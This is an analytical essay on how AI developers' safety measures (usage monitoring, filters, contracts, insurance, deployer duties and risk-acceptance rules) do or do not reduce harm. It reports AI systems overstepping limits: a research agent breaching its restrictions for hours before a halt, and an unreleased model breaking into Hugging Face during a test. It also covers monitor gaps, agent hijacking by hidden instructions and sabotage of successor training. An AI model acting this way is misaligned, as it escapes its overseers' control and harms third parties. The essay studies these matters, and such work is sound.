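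False alarms are one likely reason for stopping only half of the detected attempts. Suppose the 1,000 harmful attempts occur among 10 million conversations, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It then raises about 10,000 false alarms along with the 900 real ones, so about 8 percent of its flags are real. Reviewers who have time for half the flags, and cannot tell which to open first, will reach about 450 of the harmful attempts. A monitor that detected every attempt would reduce the expected loss from 55 units to 50 if reviewers still had time for only half the flags. Adding enough reviewers to open every flag from the original monitor would reduce it to 10.

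The table also assumes, optimistically, that the attempts a monitor misses are no more dangerous than the ones it detects. Suppose 900 of the attempts are crude, each with a 0.0005 chance of causing harm, and 100 are skilled, each with a 0.0055 chance. Together they still produce one expected incident a year. A monitor that catches every crude attempt and no skilled one has a detection rate of 90 percent. But even if staff stop everything it catches, the expected loss is 55 units, not 10.

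How fast a response has to be depends on the harm. If a fraudster drains bank accounts over a week, stopping the theft on the third day saves most of the money, so monitoring reduces the severity even when it comes too late to prevent the first loss. But if a model's answer gives a user dangerous knowledge, closing the account does not take that knowledge back. The user may still need months of laboratory work, and the police could act on a tip in that time, but then the developer is relying on someone else's response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on harms that are immediate or cannot be remedied, so monitoring has to stop the attacker during preparation to mitigate them.

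### What developers promise

The framework's "usage monitoring" claim includes most of the chain. Besides promising that monitors will catch malicious users before "an unacceptable scale of harm", OpenAI calls for detection and enforcement "within an acceptable time frame". The company also suggests ways to test this:

- testers attack each review mechanism, to measure how much it misses and how often it raises false alarms;
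- human monitoring teams have time limits for detection and enforcement, and the company looks at how well they have kept to them;
- the company measures how long it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak;
- testers try to open many accounts without anyone noticing.

For monitors that supervise AI agents, OpenAI suggests studying whether people with the right expertise understand a warning and act on it before significant harm occurs. These are good tests because they cover the response as well as detection. But OpenAI offers them as illustrations and gives no figure for how much harm or delay would be unacceptable. If its staff caught an attacker after 40 deaths, the company could argue that the claim had held, because 40 deaths is far below the framework's threshold for severe harm.

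OpenAI relies more heavily on monitoring for harmful manipulation, one of four risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The category includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI is still in the early stages of learning to assess this risk, unlike the other three. It considers many risks of this kind "best addressed" by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing the model beforehand.

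Monitoring is a sensible way to look for covert political influence campaigns, because a persuasive post looks the same whether a citizen or a hostile government asked for it, and the difference may be visible only across hundreds of accounts. Yet without an estimate of the original risk, nobody can say how far monitoring has reduced it. To protect an election, a company also has to close a network of fake accounts before the vote, although closing it afterwards may protect the next election.

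The same framework describes how OpenAI handles safety incidents in general. The company may learn of one from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. If it learns of an influence operation from the press, the public has probably already seen it. Staff then judge how serious the incident is, investigate it and, if necessary, act to contain it. The only deadlines in this account are for reports to the authorities.

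Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists, in a column headed "Mitigations", the goal of reaching an "eyes on everything" state for the company's internal AI development. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats, worrying conduct by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from the published principles for its models. As worded, the goal covers visibility and detection, but not who responds or how quickly. Anthropic recommends a more complete approach to the industry for known chemical and biological weapons, with restrictions on what models do, measures for "quickly detecting and acting on" violations, or both, and a strong case that attackers cannot reliably get around them.

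Logs may nevertheless be more useful against internal sabotage than against a request for help with weapons. Anthropic is concerned that a model could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about their safety. Such damage might take months to matter, and the company says that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. If so, noticing the sabotage is a large part of the remedy, provided that someone is then willing to discard the affected model.

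A single product can also detect misaligned behaviour without always stopping it. OpenAI's documentation for outside developers describes a system that monitors models for such behaviour and blocks some requests. For certain other requests, customers can receive alerts, but the system "does not automatically stop the conversation". The system does not monitor one type of request at all, although other safety checks still apply. Even after a block, the customer's own software has to stop carrying out the model's actions. A "monitored" conversation may therefore be one that OpenAI will cut off, or one that continues unless the customer reads an alert and acts on it.

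Sometimes the user responds to what a monitor finds. For models that work on long tasks, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. This should work well when the model oversteps against the user's wishes, but it offers little protection when the user wanted the limit broken.

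### Observability as part of the score

The safety framework of NVIDIA, a chip maker that also releases AI models, multiplies a hazard's likelihood, severity and observability into one risk score. Engineers have long done something similar in failure mode and effects analysis, a method for deciding which faults in a product or process to deal with first. They list the ways each part could fail, then score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number" of at most 1,000.

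Multiplying the scores this way makes sense only if hazards that are harder to observe score higher, so that better detection lowers the result. This is reasonable in a factory, where the detection score reflects whether inspectors will catch a fault before the product reaches a customer. Workers then routinely repair or scrap the part. With a deployed AI model, the monitor may detect a dangerous answer no earlier than the user sees it, and there is no routine way to deal with it.

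Suppose a team scores a hazard 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 8 for detection, and multiplies the scores to get 320. It then installs better logging and lowers the detection score to 2. The product drops by 75 percent, to 80, even though the harm is as frequent and severe as before and nobody has arranged to act on the logs. If the team does act on them and prevents some incidents, it may also lower the occurrence score, counting the same improvement twice.

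The total also doesn't show which factor is large. A hazard with 10 for severity and 2 for both occurrence and detection scores 40, as does a nuisance with 10 for detection and 2 for both severity and occurrence. The scores are rankings, so an 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4. In 2019, the American and German car industry associations replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with a table that gives most weight to severity. A multiplied score can still help a team decide what to look at first, since a hazard that nobody can see may do damage for a long time. Readers who want to know how much harm to expect need the separate scores and some account of the response to a detected hazard.

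### How quickly OpenAI can stop a model

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model runs on the company's research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself.

The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, and a lot of time can pass before anyone makes that decision. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the timings for a case on 20 September in which a research agent breached its restrictions. The table compares them with the limits that OpenAI announced in August and November.

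| Interval | OpenAI's stated limit | September case |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to detection | No figure | Within 15 minutes |
| From detection to an alert or human review | 30 minutes, as an aim | 3 minutes |
| From an alert to a pause | 30 minutes for the most urgent alerts, unless staff can show that the alarm is false | More than 2 hours from the start of review to the stop |
| From the decision to the halt | 35 seconds | Included above |

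Detection was quick, and so was the start of human review. But the run continued for two and a half hours, so a faster off switch would have made almost no difference. If the alert was of the most urgent kind, staff stopped the run well over an hour later than the August rule required. Even when staff meet every time limit, about an hour can pass between detection and the halt. That might be soon enough to interrupt an agent copying a very large file, but not one that only needs to send a single message.

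OpenAI says its detectors read the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. The investigators examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Until the summer of 2026, the company concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which models used tools. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring that year, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report raised doubts about Anthropic's monitoring too.

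### Deterrence and learning

Monitoring can reduce harm without stopping any particular attempt, because people who expect to get caught may not try. If half the attackers in the example gave up, the expected loss would fall from 100 units to 50, even if staff never intervened in time. Deterrence still needs a response, because attackers have to believe that something will happen to those who get caught, but the response can come after the attempt. OpenAI's framework mentions permanent bans and contact with law enforcement, either of which could deter attackers. Some of the people who give up will turn to a model that nobody monitors, so the developer's own risk will fall by more than the public's.

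Deterrence is also hard to measure. If a developer records fewer suspicious conversations after it announces its monitoring, attackers may have gone away or learned to hide better, and the logs would look the same in either case. Regular tests of how often an expert can evade the monitor would help to tell the two apart.

The evidence that monitoring reduces risk is clearer when a developer uses what it learns to fix a problem. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long pieces of work. It trained a model to remember them better, and the model then stayed aligned for longer. 日本時事新聞 reports that after the September breach, the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, looked for the cause and added further barriers. These steps may make another breach less likely, though they did not undo that one. A developer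 that claims monitoring reduced risk in this way should be able to name what it repaired, because the reduction comes from the repair.

### When prevention costs too much

Developers have a good case for relying on monitoring where prevention would block a lot of legitimate use. A security engineer looking for weaknesses in an employer's software asks many of the questions a criminal would. A filter that blocks those questions stops both, much as the Jev filter blocked some harmless questions along with the harmful ones. A monitor can let the questions through and look for a pattern over time.

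Suppose, using the same invented figures, that a filter stops 90 percent of the harmful attempts but wrongly refuses 1 percent of the 10 million harmless conversations. The expected loss falls from 100 units to 10, with about 100,000 wrongful refusals. Monitoring that stops 45 percent of the attempts leaves an expected loss of 55 units and refuses almost nobody, but reviewers read about 5,000 harmless conversations, which reduces users' privacy. If a unit is $1 million, the filter prevents $45 million more in damage than monitoring does, or $450 for each wrongful refusal. Most people who get a refusal lose a few minutes, so in their case the filter is clearly worth it. But a hospital's security team that gets one in the middle of an attack could lose far more than $450.

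The value of monitoring also depends on the type of harm. Monitoring works best when damage builds up over many exchanges, as in an influence campaign, or when a pause does little harm because the user can resume the work. It is a poor substitute for a filter when a single answer could be enough to cause the harm. Anthropic's plan for known chemical and biological weapons reflects this. The company keeps its filters in place, exempts some trusted users from them, and continually looks for new jailbreaks.

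## Passing risk to users, deployers and the public

Developers run their own filters and monitors, but they leave other safety work, and much of the cost of harm, to others. Suppose a clinic builds a chatbot on a developer's model, and the chatbot tells a patient to take too much of a sedative. If the clinic has agreed to pay any damages the developer owes, the contract shifts that cost to the clinic. If the developer's rules require a nurse to check every dose, they shift the duty to prevent the harm to the clinic. And if the drowsy patient drives and hits a cyclist, some of the harm falls on someone who had no agreement with the developer or the clinic.

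People call all three "transfer", though the usual definitions are about money. The UN's disaster-risk office, in a passage included in Fraunhofer's *Risk Transfer*, defines it as shifting "the financial consequences of particular risks" to another party, which gets some benefit in exchange. The cyclist gets no benefit, so by this definition nobody has transferred a risk to the cyclist. *Chapter 6 Managing Portfolios of Insurable Risks*, from an insurance textbook, separates duty from cost by grouping "risk control transfer" with loss prevention and not with financial transfers such as insurance. A nurse who checks doses can prevent an overdose, while a promise to pay prevents one only if it makes somebody more careful.

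### Who pays

In the invented example, one incident a year causes an expected loss of 100 units. The next table assumes that outsiders suffer all of the harm and that compensation can fully make up for it. The second assumption is optimistic when people die.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected loss | Customer's | Outsiders' | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer compensates everyone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
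| Customer has agreed to pay instead | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Customer has agreed to pay but can afford only 30 per incident, and outsiders cannot win a case against the developer | 0 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Customer has agreed to pay, and adds a check that prevents 60% of incidents | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The developer's expected loss is zero in each of the last three rows, but only the check makes harm less likely. The customer who can afford 30 units is the realistic case for a catastrophe, because an indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's losses) is worth no more than the assets of whoever gives it, and few companies that build on a model could pay for $1 billion of damage.

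Moving the cost can also leave the total higher than necessary. Suppose a filter would cost the developer 20 units a year and prevent 90 percent of the harm, worth 90 units. A developer that compensates everyone harmed would save 90 units by spending 20. If its customers bear the losses instead, the developer would spend 20 units and save nothing, unless customers notice the difference and pay more for the safer model. ISO allows for such effects in a note to its definition of risk treatment, where it says that treatment "can create new risks or modify existing risks".

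ISO still has a good reason to count risk sharing as a treatment, because it judges risk by an organisation's own objectives. Suppose a bakery has a 1 percent chance each year of a fire that would cost it $500,000 and put it out of business. Its expected loss is $5,000 a year. An insurer with 10,000 such bakeries expects about 100 fires a year and can plan for them. For a premium somewhat above $5,000, the insurer covers a loss that would otherwise close the bakery, and both sides enter the deal voluntarily.

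The cyclist has no such deal, and the contract between the clinic and the developer at best settles which of them pays the hospital bill. ISO's reasoning also depends on which objective the organisation is considering. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that advanced AI "benefits all of humanity", and a contract that leaves the number of injuries unchanged does not reduce the risk to that objective.

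### What the contracts move

Individuals who use ChatGPT outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), and individual users of Claude accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Businesses sign Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* or OpenAI's services agreement, which appears below in its May 2025 version. Indemnities in these contracts cover third-party claims, and the limits on liability apply only as far as the law allows.

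| Contract | Who indemnifies the developer | What the developer indemnifies | Most the developer owes otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Only users that are businesses, for claims over their use | Nothing | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, individuals | Every user, for claims over their use | Nothing | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
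| OpenAI, businesses | The customer, for its applications, its content and any use that breaks the agreement | Intellectual property claims | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Anthropic, businesses | The customer, for its inputs and data and any use that breaks the rules | Intellectual property claims | 12 months' fees |

Suppose someone has subscribed to an AI agent for a year at $20 a month, and the agent wastes $10,000 using their payment card. The subscriber could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and would bear nearly all of the loss. OpenAI tells individuals that they use the model's output at their "sole risk".

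Business customers get real protection in one area, copyright. If a publisher sues a customer for infringement in the model's output, the developer will usually defend the customer and pay. Neither company makes that promise about injuries. If the injured cyclist sued OpenAI over the clinic's chatbot, the clinic would have to defend OpenAI. Anthropic's clause looks narrower because it does not mention the customer's applications, but a lawyer could read it broadly, since nearly every answer starts from somebody's input. Under either clause, the cyclist can still sue the developer, because a contract does not bind people who never agreed to it.

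OpenAI's business agreement uses "mitigation" in two senses. Customers may not bypass OpenAI's "safety mitigations", which are presumably things like filters. Under a separate clause headed "Mitigation", if a service seems likely to attract an infringement claim, OpenAI will buy the right to continue, change the service, or end the contract and refund unused payments. Lawyers normally use the word for steps like these, which reduce a legal risk but have little to do with safety.

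A contract can also give customers a reason to keep safeguards switched on. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, a business loses its protection against copyright claims if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant filtering or safety features. A similar condition would be useful for injuries, but OpenAI gives customers no protection against injury claims that it could withdraw. OpenAI also excludes beta services from its indemnities, so customers who try unfinished products bear more of the cost.

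### Insurers become warier

A clinic that has taken on these costs may hope that its insurer will pay. Ordinary liability policies often did not mention AI, so they may have covered AI losses by default. The law firm Fenwick compares this to "silent cyber", the period when old policies covered hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by adding exclusions and began to sell separate cyber policies.

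Insurers have begun to exclude AI in the same way. In 2025 Berkley, a US insurer, introduced what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. The exclusion reportedly applies even when a policyholder fails to recognise AI content that someone else made (Carrier Management, 2026).

Three more exclusions, all for generative AI, took effect in January 2026. The Insurance Services Office, a Verisk business that is unrelated to the standards body ISO, wrote them as standard policy wording. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked for them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury,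 which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. The third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or finished work.

All three exclusions are optional, and in July 2026 it was still unclear how many insurers would use them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who spoke to Carrier Management, had seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them and expected rapid adoption. But she also thought some insurers would charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, argued that without them underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". Other policies may still cover some losses. The law firm Jones Day (2026) mentions cyber insurance for business interruption and directors' insurance for claims that a company overstated what its AI could do.

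Insurers have reason to be nervous about covering AI. The broker Gallagher counted a 978 percent rise in AI lawsuits between 2021 and 2025. Most of the lawsuits have concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, so insurers probably have little experience to help them price the risk that AI causes a death or serious injury.

The developer does not cover injuries, and the clinic's insurer may have excluded them, in which case the clinic has to pay compensation from its own assets. McMullin advised policyholders to use "other avenues of risk mitigation" to close gaps in their coverage. In that sense, a second insurance policy and a nurse who checks doses could both be mitigation, though only the nurse makes an overdose less likely. An insurer that prices the risk might ask about the nurse before it quotes, but an insurer that excludes AI altogether has no reason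 to.

### Handing over the duty

There is a strong case for moving the duty to a deployer, the business that puts a model to use. A clinic knows a patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines, while the developer's filter processes only a few lines of text. The clinic also decides whether the chatbot may talk to patients. But the transfer makes people safer only if the recipient has the information to recognize the danger, the means to address it and an obligation to do so.

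Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in a version that took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, lists eleven areas in which a model's recommendation could seriously affect someone, including medicine, credit, hiring and housing. Before anyone relies on such a recommendation, Anthropic's customers must have a qualified person "meaningfully review" it, with the authority to change it. They must also tell the person affected that AI played a part. Some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, do not need a reviewer.

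A 2025 Anthropic update limited these requirements to outputs that consumers see. The current policy also covers an employer that uses a model internally to rank job applicants, who can lose a job because of output they may never see.

The clinic does well on all three counts, since its nurses have the information and the training, and the policy obliges them to check. But Anthropic can monitor only what the model writes, not what the nurse does. It can ask customers how they use the service and suspend those that break the rules, but a nurse who approves 300 recommendations a shift without reading them leaves much the same record as one who checks them carefully. Better evidence would be how often the nurses change a recommendation, or how many planted errors they catch.

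The rules for machinery are better still. When a model controls equipment that could injure someone, limits on speed, force or temperature must come from the equipment itself or from "a controller independent of model output". A person must be able to stop the machine at any time, and the machine must go to a safe state if the connection to Anthropic's service fails. These limits work even if the model makes a mistake while the operator is looking elsewhere, and they would rank well above a warning in ISO/IEC's order of measures. The factory's managers are also the right people to set them, since only they know where people will be standing.

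Individual users are in a weaker position. OpenAI makes users "responsible for actions" its agents take and requires oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Users have to set limits, review what the agent does and watch their accounts. They can reasonably decide how much money an agent may spend, but would struggle much more to notice that hidden instructions in a web page have hijacked the agent, a danger that OpenAI has measured and most users have never heard of. Reviewing everything also takes time. If an agent takes 300 small actions to book a holiday and each takes 20 seconds to check, the review lasts 100 minutes, so the agent may save the user no time. The clause makes users responsible for more than they can realistically check, so a low default spending limit would probably protect them better.

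Trusted-access programmes pass on more of the duty to prevent misuse, but to organisations better able to carry it out. Anthropic lets some organisations apply for looser safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and its Life Sciences Verification Program. A security company that is accepted can ask questions the filters would normally block, but it must prevent its staff from misusing the access and protect its passwords from theft. Most such companies have the knowledge and staff to do this. Whether the programme counts as mitigation depends on what it is compared with. Giving access only to vetted companies is safer than giving it to everybody, but riskier than keeping the filters on for all customers. The benefit to defenders may justify the added risk.

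Anthropic sometimes counts its contract with a customer as part of the mitigation. It may adjust its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges that the contract and the safeguards together are "adequate to mitigate the potential harms". A customer's promise not to use a model in a certain way reduces risk if the customer keeps it. But to support a claim that the risk is mitigated, the developer needs some way to find out whether the customer has kept the promise.

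### Releasing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights hands almost all later safety work to others at once. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, explains that OpenAI cannot add safeguards or revoke access after release. It says that in some contexts businesses "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protection in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI called the document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems and decide how to keep them safe.

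The card gives well-meaning businesses useful information. In a test of factual knowledge without web access, the larger model answered 78 percent of questions wrongly and the smaller one 91 percent. OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can contain material that breaks its safety policies, and advises businesses to filter or summarise it before showing it to users.

A business's means of managing the risk are more mixed. Both models were generally worse than OpenAI's o4-mini at following a business's standing instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, so a business may find it harder to stop jailbreaks with instructions alone. But it can retrain the model to resist the jailbreaks it encounters, or use gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable OpenAI models that judge content against a policy the business writes. The obligation to manage the risk is weakest,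 because the models come with a usage policy but OpenAI cannot cut off a business that ignores it.

This guidance does not stop someone who downloads the model to do harm, because that person can train the refusals away. For that case, OpenAI argued that the inherent risk was low enough to release the model. It trained its own versions of the larger model to comply with dangerous requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even these did not reach its "High" capability threshold. Outside experts made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI also compared the model with other open models, which is an argument about marginal risk. If these arguments are right, the release may have been reasonable, but it would be misleading to say that downstream safeguards had mitigated the risk from attackers.

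### Leaving persuasion to society

The public is the hardest recipient to assess, because nobody acts for it as a whole. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a potentially severe risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the threshold for the highest level, at which a model could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, arguing that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level".

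OpenAI still prohibited the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigated influence operations. It also sat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where images and videos come from, and supported state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. But Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the removal. Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem but wrote that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook", because no society could cope with a model at the old top level and because a developer should look for such abilities long before models have them.

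OpenAI has a point about society's role, since a good system for tracing the origin of videos helps no matter which company's model made them. But Mowshowitz is right about testing, because OpenAI can measure how persuasive an unreleased model is and voters cannot. Voters also usually cannot see the network of fake accounts behind a message. A social media platform may see the network and can remove it, but the platform never agreed to take over this job from OpenAI.

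OpenAI took back part of the duty in May 2026, when it included harmful manipulation in its newer framework. The framework describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how persuasive a model would have to become before OpenAI added safeguards or withheld it.

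## When the remaining risk is called acceptable

Filters, monitors and contracts all leave some risk, and the developer has to decide whether to release the model anyway. When a developer writes that it has "adequately" or "sufficiently" mitigated a risk, it is usually reporting this decision, which depends on both how well the safeguards work and how much risk the company is willing to accept.

Suppose a filter cuts the expected loss in the invented example from 100 units a year to 40. A company that tolerates 50 units can call the risk sufficiently mitigated, but one that tolerates only 20 cannot, even though the filter and the danger to the public are the same. A company that tolerates 100 could have released the model without the filter. To check such a claim, a reader needs to know both the residual risk and the company's risk tolerance, which is the most risk it says it will accept.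 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish procedures for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but they do not publish a limit that specifies probability and severity, as ISO/IEC ask. The procedures differ in who decides and in what the company compares the risk with.

### Google's four steps

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets out the clearest sequence. The company assesses a model's inherent risk, applies safeguards, assesses the residual risk and then decides whether to accept it.

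The first step mostly tests the model's ability. Google calls its ability thresholds for severe harm "critical capability levels", and has added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Testers give the model extra tools and computing power because others will do the same after release. Google also sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level, so that a model does not pass the level unnoticed between rounds of testing.

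If a model reaches none of these levels, Google deems its risk acceptable, because the model should not be able to contribute much to serious harm. This judgment is about the model's capabilities and implies nothing about its safeguards. It depends on the accuracy of the tests, and developers do misjudge their models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

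If a model reaches a level for misuse, Google looks at how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse and with what results, and what other public models can do. At a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An "appropriate governance function" then makes the decision, but Google does not say which committee or executive that is.

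Google's framework also doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Its rule is circular, because residual risk counts as acceptable if Google assesses that safeguards have brought it "to an acceptable level". The glossary refers readers to the capability levels, but those describe what a model can do, not how much danger may remain after safeguards. In practice the decision depends on the framework's list of considerations, which Google does not weight. Google admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Two careful committees could therefore follow the framework, read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions.

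The rules on protecting a model's weights are more concrete, but they have exceptions. Google recommends a security level for each critical capability level, using a five-step scale from the research institute RAND. A model that falls short of the recommended level can still pass if Google judges that its security is adequate, for example because it matches the security others apply to similar models, or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

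### Who accepts the risk at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the High threshold, the model's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff choose a measure for each safeguard and the score it must reach, then write a report on the ways harm could occur, how well the safeguards work against each, what risk remains and what the evidence doesn't cover.

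A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group considers this report, the model's abilities, the expected threats and the risk that rivals' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", and may do so without the group. The board of directors can reverse a decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms.

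Saying that OpenAI has sufficiently minimised a risk therefore means, among other things, that its chief executive or a delegate accepted the remaining risk. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer than Google's because the public knows whom to hold responsible. It also gives the decision to someone with strong commercial reasons to release the model.

Observers disagree about how much "sufficiently minimize" demands. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced the current version, OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch found the same version better structured than its predecessor but objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

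The criticism is fair. Requiring a score for each safeguard is an improvement, but OpenAI picks the scores case by case. The wording would allow a filter that has to stop 90 percent of harmful attempts or one that has to stop 99 percent, and the first leaves ten times the expected loss of the second.

Developers have also tried naming the acceptable level. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed release only if a model scored "medium" or lower with its safeguards on. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 held back a model with "high" risk until safeguards reduced it to "moderate", meaning roughly that the model would not give significant help towards any of the threat scenarios Meta had listed. A named level is useful if it describes something testers can observe, though people can still argue about what counts as significant help. In 2025, OpenAI dropped its "medium" level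 and stopped repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model, a practice it now calls flawed. A model that refuses every test question will get a low score even if a simple jailbreak would restore the ability.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* uses stricter wording. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. It has at times treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that it had. It also documents why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that judgement. If OpenAI published this documentation, outsiders could watch for those changes.

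### Accepting a Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, and requires staff to halt development until the company has specified them. OpenAI had not yet specified these safeguards, although in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

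The company paused work on Astra. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and, in its view, no longer fitted the systems it was building. According to Constantin, OpenAI had also paused its largest training run and about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical for cybersecurity and described the required safeguards. OpenAI then released the model. Four weeks later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The paper also argued that any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) should continue only if it has structured safety documentation, and called full safety cases an aspiration.

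OpenAI deserves credit for pausing as its framework required, which was surely expensive. But it wrote the standard for Critical models while one was awaiting release. Astra's safeguards may well have been strong, but there was no requirement, set before OpenAI knew what the model could do, that outsiders could compare them with.

### Three baselines

A developer that calls the remaining risk low has to judge it by some standard. It can use absolute risk, which is the harm people should expect from the model, or marginal risk, which is the harm the model adds when other models are already available. It can also weigh the risk against the benefit and accept a larger risk if the model does enough good.

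Suppose five developers offer similar models, and each model causes an expected loss of 100 units a year, so that the public loses 500. If one developer withdraws its model, 80 percent of the harmful attempts made with it move to the other four models, and the remaining 20 percent never happen. Then

marginal risk = total loss with the model − total loss without it = 500 − 480 = 20 units.

The same calculation applies to each of the five, so their marginal risks add up to 100 units while the public loses 500. The other 400 units are missing from that total because each developer calculates its marginal risk assuming that the other four models stay available. If all five developers withdrew, attackers would have no model to move to and the 500 units of loss would disappear. All five models would pass a rule that allowed each developer a marginal risk of 25 units.

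Marginal risk is nevertheless the right figure for some decisions. A developer that cannot influence anyone else would prevent 20 units of harm, not 100, by withdrawing its model. If withdrawal would also deprive hospitals of a useful tool, the developer should weigh that loss against the 20 units.

The calculation depends heavily on the 80 percent figure, which nobody can observe directly. If half the attempts would move to another model, the marginal risk is 50 units, and if 95 percent would move, it is 5. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to assume a high figure. The figure also varies with the harm. A fraudster who wants help with phishing emails can switch models in minutes. But if only one model can help design a new pathogen, nobody can switch, and the marginal risk is the full 100 units. The argument is therefore weakest for the most capable model, which is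 often the one under discussion.

Comparing risks with benefits introduces another way to go wrong. Suppose each model brings its users benefits worth 90 units a year.

| Comparison | Benefit counted | Harm counted | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both absolute | 90 | 100 | Withhold |
| All the benefit, marginal harm | 90 | 20 | Release |
| Both marginal, if users switch as readily as attackers | 18 | 20 | Withhold |

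The middle row includes all of the model's benefits but only a fifth of its harm. If attackers can switch to another model, ordinary users probably can too, in which case most of the benefit would also remain if the model were withdrawn. If a developer has evidence that its model's benefits are harder to replace than its harms, for instance because the model is much better than others at medicine but no better at hacking, it should present that evidence. Even a correct sum doesn't show whether the people who bear the harm are the ones who benefit.

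### Which baseline the companies use

Google measures risk against different baselines at different steps. It sets its misuse thresholds by the harm a model would add to a world without generative AI, so a dangerous ability still counts when rivals' models already have it. When Google decides whether to accept the residual risk, however, it may consider that similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. A model can therefore cross the threshold and still be judged acceptable because it adds little to what attackers can get elsewhere. OpenAI similarly measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, then counts rivals' current models when it judges its safeguards.

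Google does not consider rivals' models when choosing deployment safeguards for models that might escape human control or automate AI research. This makes sense because withholding a model that would sabotage its own developer's work prevents that sabotage, and there is no attacker who could switch to a rival's model instead.

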